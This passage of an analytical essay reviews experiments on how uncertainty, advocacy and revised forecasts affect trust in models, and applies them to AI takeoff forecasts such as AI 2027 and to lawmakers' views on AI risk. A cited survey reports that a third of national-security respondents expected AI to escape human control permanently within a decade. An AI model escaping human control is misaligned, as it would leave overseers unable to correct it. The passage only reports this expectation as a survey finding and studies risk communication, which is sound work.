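An effect of −0.55 means that about 71 percent of the readers who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the average reader of the vague sentence did. For the numerical range, the share was 56 percent. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range, and the range had no detectable effect on trust.

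Even a very wide range did not significantly reduce trust in one test, where participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. But all of these numbers described the present or recent past, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future. Reactions also vary between countries, according to a later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*.

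Hiding uncertainty can reduce trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial with about 330 people, participants read either a confident or a cautious government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. Both groups trusted the speaker equally at first. After they read conflicting information, those who had seen the confident version trusted the speaker 0.34 standard deviations less.

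An alarming forecast can raise support for using a model, but that support can fall when scientists revise the forecast. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner of Cornell University tested ways of talking about epidemic models on more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020. A text that stressed catastrophe raised support for using the models by 21 percent, mostly among people who knew less about science, according to the university's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). But news that scientists had reversed their projections was associated with lower trust in science, as Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*.

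The source of the criticism mattered too. Support for using the models dropped by 13 percent after participants read a critical quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, probably because participants expected it. If the same is true of AI, criticism from a researcher who worries about AI risk will reduce support for a takeoff model more than criticism from a longtime sceptic.

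**Advocacy** seems to hurt scientists' credibility less than they fear. John Kotcher and colleagues showed each person in a nationally representative sample of American adults one of six Facebook statements by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from a recent finding to support for a specific policy. According to the publisher's summary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), the scientist lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Another statement also backed a specific policy, limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants, and did not hurt his credibility, so the controversy over nuclear power may have mattered more than the advocacy. The study tested a single post by a stranger, which is mild compared with years of campaigning.

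### Experiments on officials

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, saw new results whose size and precision varied at random, and then assigned probabilities again.

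The standard for comparison was Bayes' rule, which gives new evidence more weight when it is more precise:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate), where *k* = *v*₀ / (*v*₀ + *v*₁)

Here *v*₀ is the variance of the old belief and *v*₁ is the variance of the new result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 3 points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds a rise of 5 points. If the study's variance is also 1, *k* is 0.5 and the official should now expect a rise of 4 points. If the study's variance is 9, *k* is 0.1 and the official should expect 3.2.

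Participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. They also changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect almost 10 percent more from a programme than they should, and to put a range around that estimate that was 31 percent too narrow. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they began with higher expectations and more confidence, although they knew less about the programmes.

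An official who sees a takeoff forecast may therefore remember the median date and ignore the decades of uncertainty around it. Vivalt and Coville found that people paid more attention to precision when they saw the sample size instead of a confidence interval. Takeoff modellers have no sample size to report, because no one has observed a takeoff. They could instead give the chance that a milestone arrives before a date the official cares about, such as the next election. The preference for good news may also make officials slow to accept warnings about AI, but this is a guess, because the experiment was about programmes that many participants probably wanted to succeed.

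Research can change what officials do when it comes with an easy action. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) found that mayors and other officials in a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities were willing to pay for research findings and changed their beliefs after seeing them. Telling mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The researchers supplied a template for the letter, but legislators have no ready-made remedy for AI takeoff.

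The largest experiment on lawmakers and AI tested only whether they paid attention. Schiff and Schiff (2024) emailed about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021, as they recount in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man whom facial recognition had misidentified. Others gave expert information or only described the organisation that sent them. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the emails that only described the organisation, and expert information did about as well. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, and in many offices an assistant probably did the clicking. The researchers registered their plan in advance, according to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, which makes it less likely that they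 picked a flattering result.

### Legislators and AI risk since 2025

Until recently, there was very little evidence about officials' views of AI. At the start of 2025, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) could cite only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions of AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Newer studies provide more evidence about what officials believe than about which arguments persuaded them.

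In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 people in national security, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that their median best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was 2032. A third expected AI to escape human control permanently within ten years, and 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), also from the institute, acknowledges that the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the institute's staff describes respondents as "very confident" that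 AI will operate outside human control within ten years. That description is hard to reconcile with the survey's figure of one third, and a sceptical official who compared the two would have a reason to distrust both.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, briefed members of both houses of the British Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A later post puts the number of lawmakers briefed at more than 140. ControlAI counts more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and it takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, eleven MPs also co-sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk, though the House had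 not considered it when that post appeared.

A group that began with few supporters clearly persuaded many lawmakers to sign a warning. But there was no comparison group, those who agreed to a meeting may already have been worried, and signing a statement commits a lawmaker to little. The counts also don't show whether any forecast helped persuade the signers.

Politicians who believe that powerful AI is near may still want different things done about it. The analysis *What Washington Says About AGI* used a scoring prompt to rate politicians' statements and identified roughly 20 members of Congress who take such AI seriously. Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal worry about its safety, while Representative Rick Crawford does not discuss the risk of extinction.

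### Practices meant to earn trust

In June 2020 Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature*, "Five ways to ensure that models serve society". They asked modellers to test their assumptions, avoid more complexity than the data can support, be open about the interests and purposes behind a model, and say when they do not know. They also warned that focusing on a single number can lead people to overlook other ways of seeing a problem. The advice is sensible and applies to many past failures, but the manifesto did not test whether following it makes anyone trust a model more.

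The evidence for particular practices mostly concerns accuracy:

- **Open code** lets outsiders find mistakes or, as with CovidSim, confirm the published results.
- **Sensitivity analysis**, in which modellers change the inputs to see which ones matter, shows where better data would help but does not reduce structural uncertainty.
- **Combining models** tends to improve short-term forecasts. Estee Cramer and colleagues compared forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths and found in 2022 that a combination of many groups' models was more reliably accurate than the individual models. It fails when all the groups share a wrong assumption, as with Omicron's severity.
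- **Scoring past forecasts** identifies people worth listening to. In tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, some forecasters did well year after year, which is where the term "superforecaster" comes from.

Vivalt and Coville cite experiments in which officials or aid staff interpreted evidence better after they saw several studies combined, discussed them together or received training. These experiments are the closest evidence that such practices help the people who use research.

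The public seems to want openness. In *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, 92 percent of a British online panel thought governments should make sure people know how models inform policy. But people who want an explanation may not trust the model after hearing one.

### How AI takeoff models compare

The AI Futures Project's models do fairly well on openness. The team published the code behind *AI 2027*, and its newer model has a website where visitors can change the inputs and see how the forecast dates change. The critic titotal used that openness to find serious faults, which a sceptical official could quote against the whole project. The team then replaced the model and explained how much each change moved the dates, which should count in its favour with an official who looks further.

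Independent replication is weaker. Outsiders have rerun the code, and others have built their own AI takeoff models, but many of the builders know one another and draw on the same few sources, especially METR's measurements, so agreement among their models adds only a little evidence. If rival groups ran their models on identical inputs, as the National Academies recommended for nuclear winter, officials could see how much of the forecast depends on one group's equations.

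Few campaigners grade their own predictions in public, so the *AI 2027* team gains some credibility by publishing its scores. The team would gain more from an outside scorer, which would be cheap.

The models' dependence on judgement hurts their credibility more. In August 2026 the team's own members gave median dates more than two years apart, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that the model just repeats each forecaster's opinion. The best reply is that the model shows which inputs the forecasters disagree about, so new evidence on one of them can narrow the gap. Kokotajlo's calculation from programmers' productivity takes a minute on a calculator, and officials may find it more convincing than thousands of simulations because they can see its guesses.

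Withheld evidence is probably the biggest obstacle to winning officials' trust. The estimate that changed the team's forecast dates most in 2026 rests on data that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Officials can't check that data, so they have to trust METR or set the estimate aside. Governments that used the acid rain model, by contrast, could correct their own data and ask for another run. A government could partly fix this by requiring AI companies to show such evidence to its own experts, even if the public never sees it.

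Kokotajlo and his team also campaign for specific restrictions. Kotcher's results suggest that this need not damage their credibility much with the public, but it gives an official who dislikes the restrictions an easy reason to dismiss the forecast, as Sagan's critics did with nuclear winter. Kokotajlo's history makes him somewhat more credible. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose valuable shares. That is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about dates.

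On Cash's checklist, the models have become more relevant since they began to estimate how much delay waiting periods would cause, because legislators can enact waiting periods. The models are weakest on fairness, because no government chose their questions or helped to select their inputs. A public body that ran the models itself, with inputs from both critics and believers, would do more to fix this than better equations would.

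Frequent revision is another danger, given Kreps and Kriner's findings, and the team has moved its dates both earlier and later. But it now publishes updates several times a year. If officials expect a new estimate every few months, as governments expected regular reviews under the ozone treaty, they may see a changed date as routine rather than as a retreat.

### The case for a vivid scenario

A careful model can't help an official who doesn't read it. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, but he probably would not have read its technical supplements instead. A story can also explain how events lead to one another, which a table of dates does not. For example, it can show how a race between two countries might make each accept dangers it would otherwise refuse. Kreps and Kriner's 21 percent increase suggests that dramatic warnings persuade people who would not follow the details.

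The experiments support this case only in part. Schiff and Schiff's stories were about things that had happened or were under way, and plain expert information drew just as much attention. Extinction may also be a poor subject for a mass audience. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, by the Brussels research group CFG, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk moved them least, while those about jobs and children moved them most. Legislators who deal with national security may respond differently from the public.

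A vivid scenario is probably worth publishing if its authors give its probability as prominently as the story. Readers of the vaccine announcements trusted the cautious speaker as much as the confident one at first, and more after the news changed. The team behind *AI 2027* could have noted under the title that the year was not its median estimate, with very little harm to the story.
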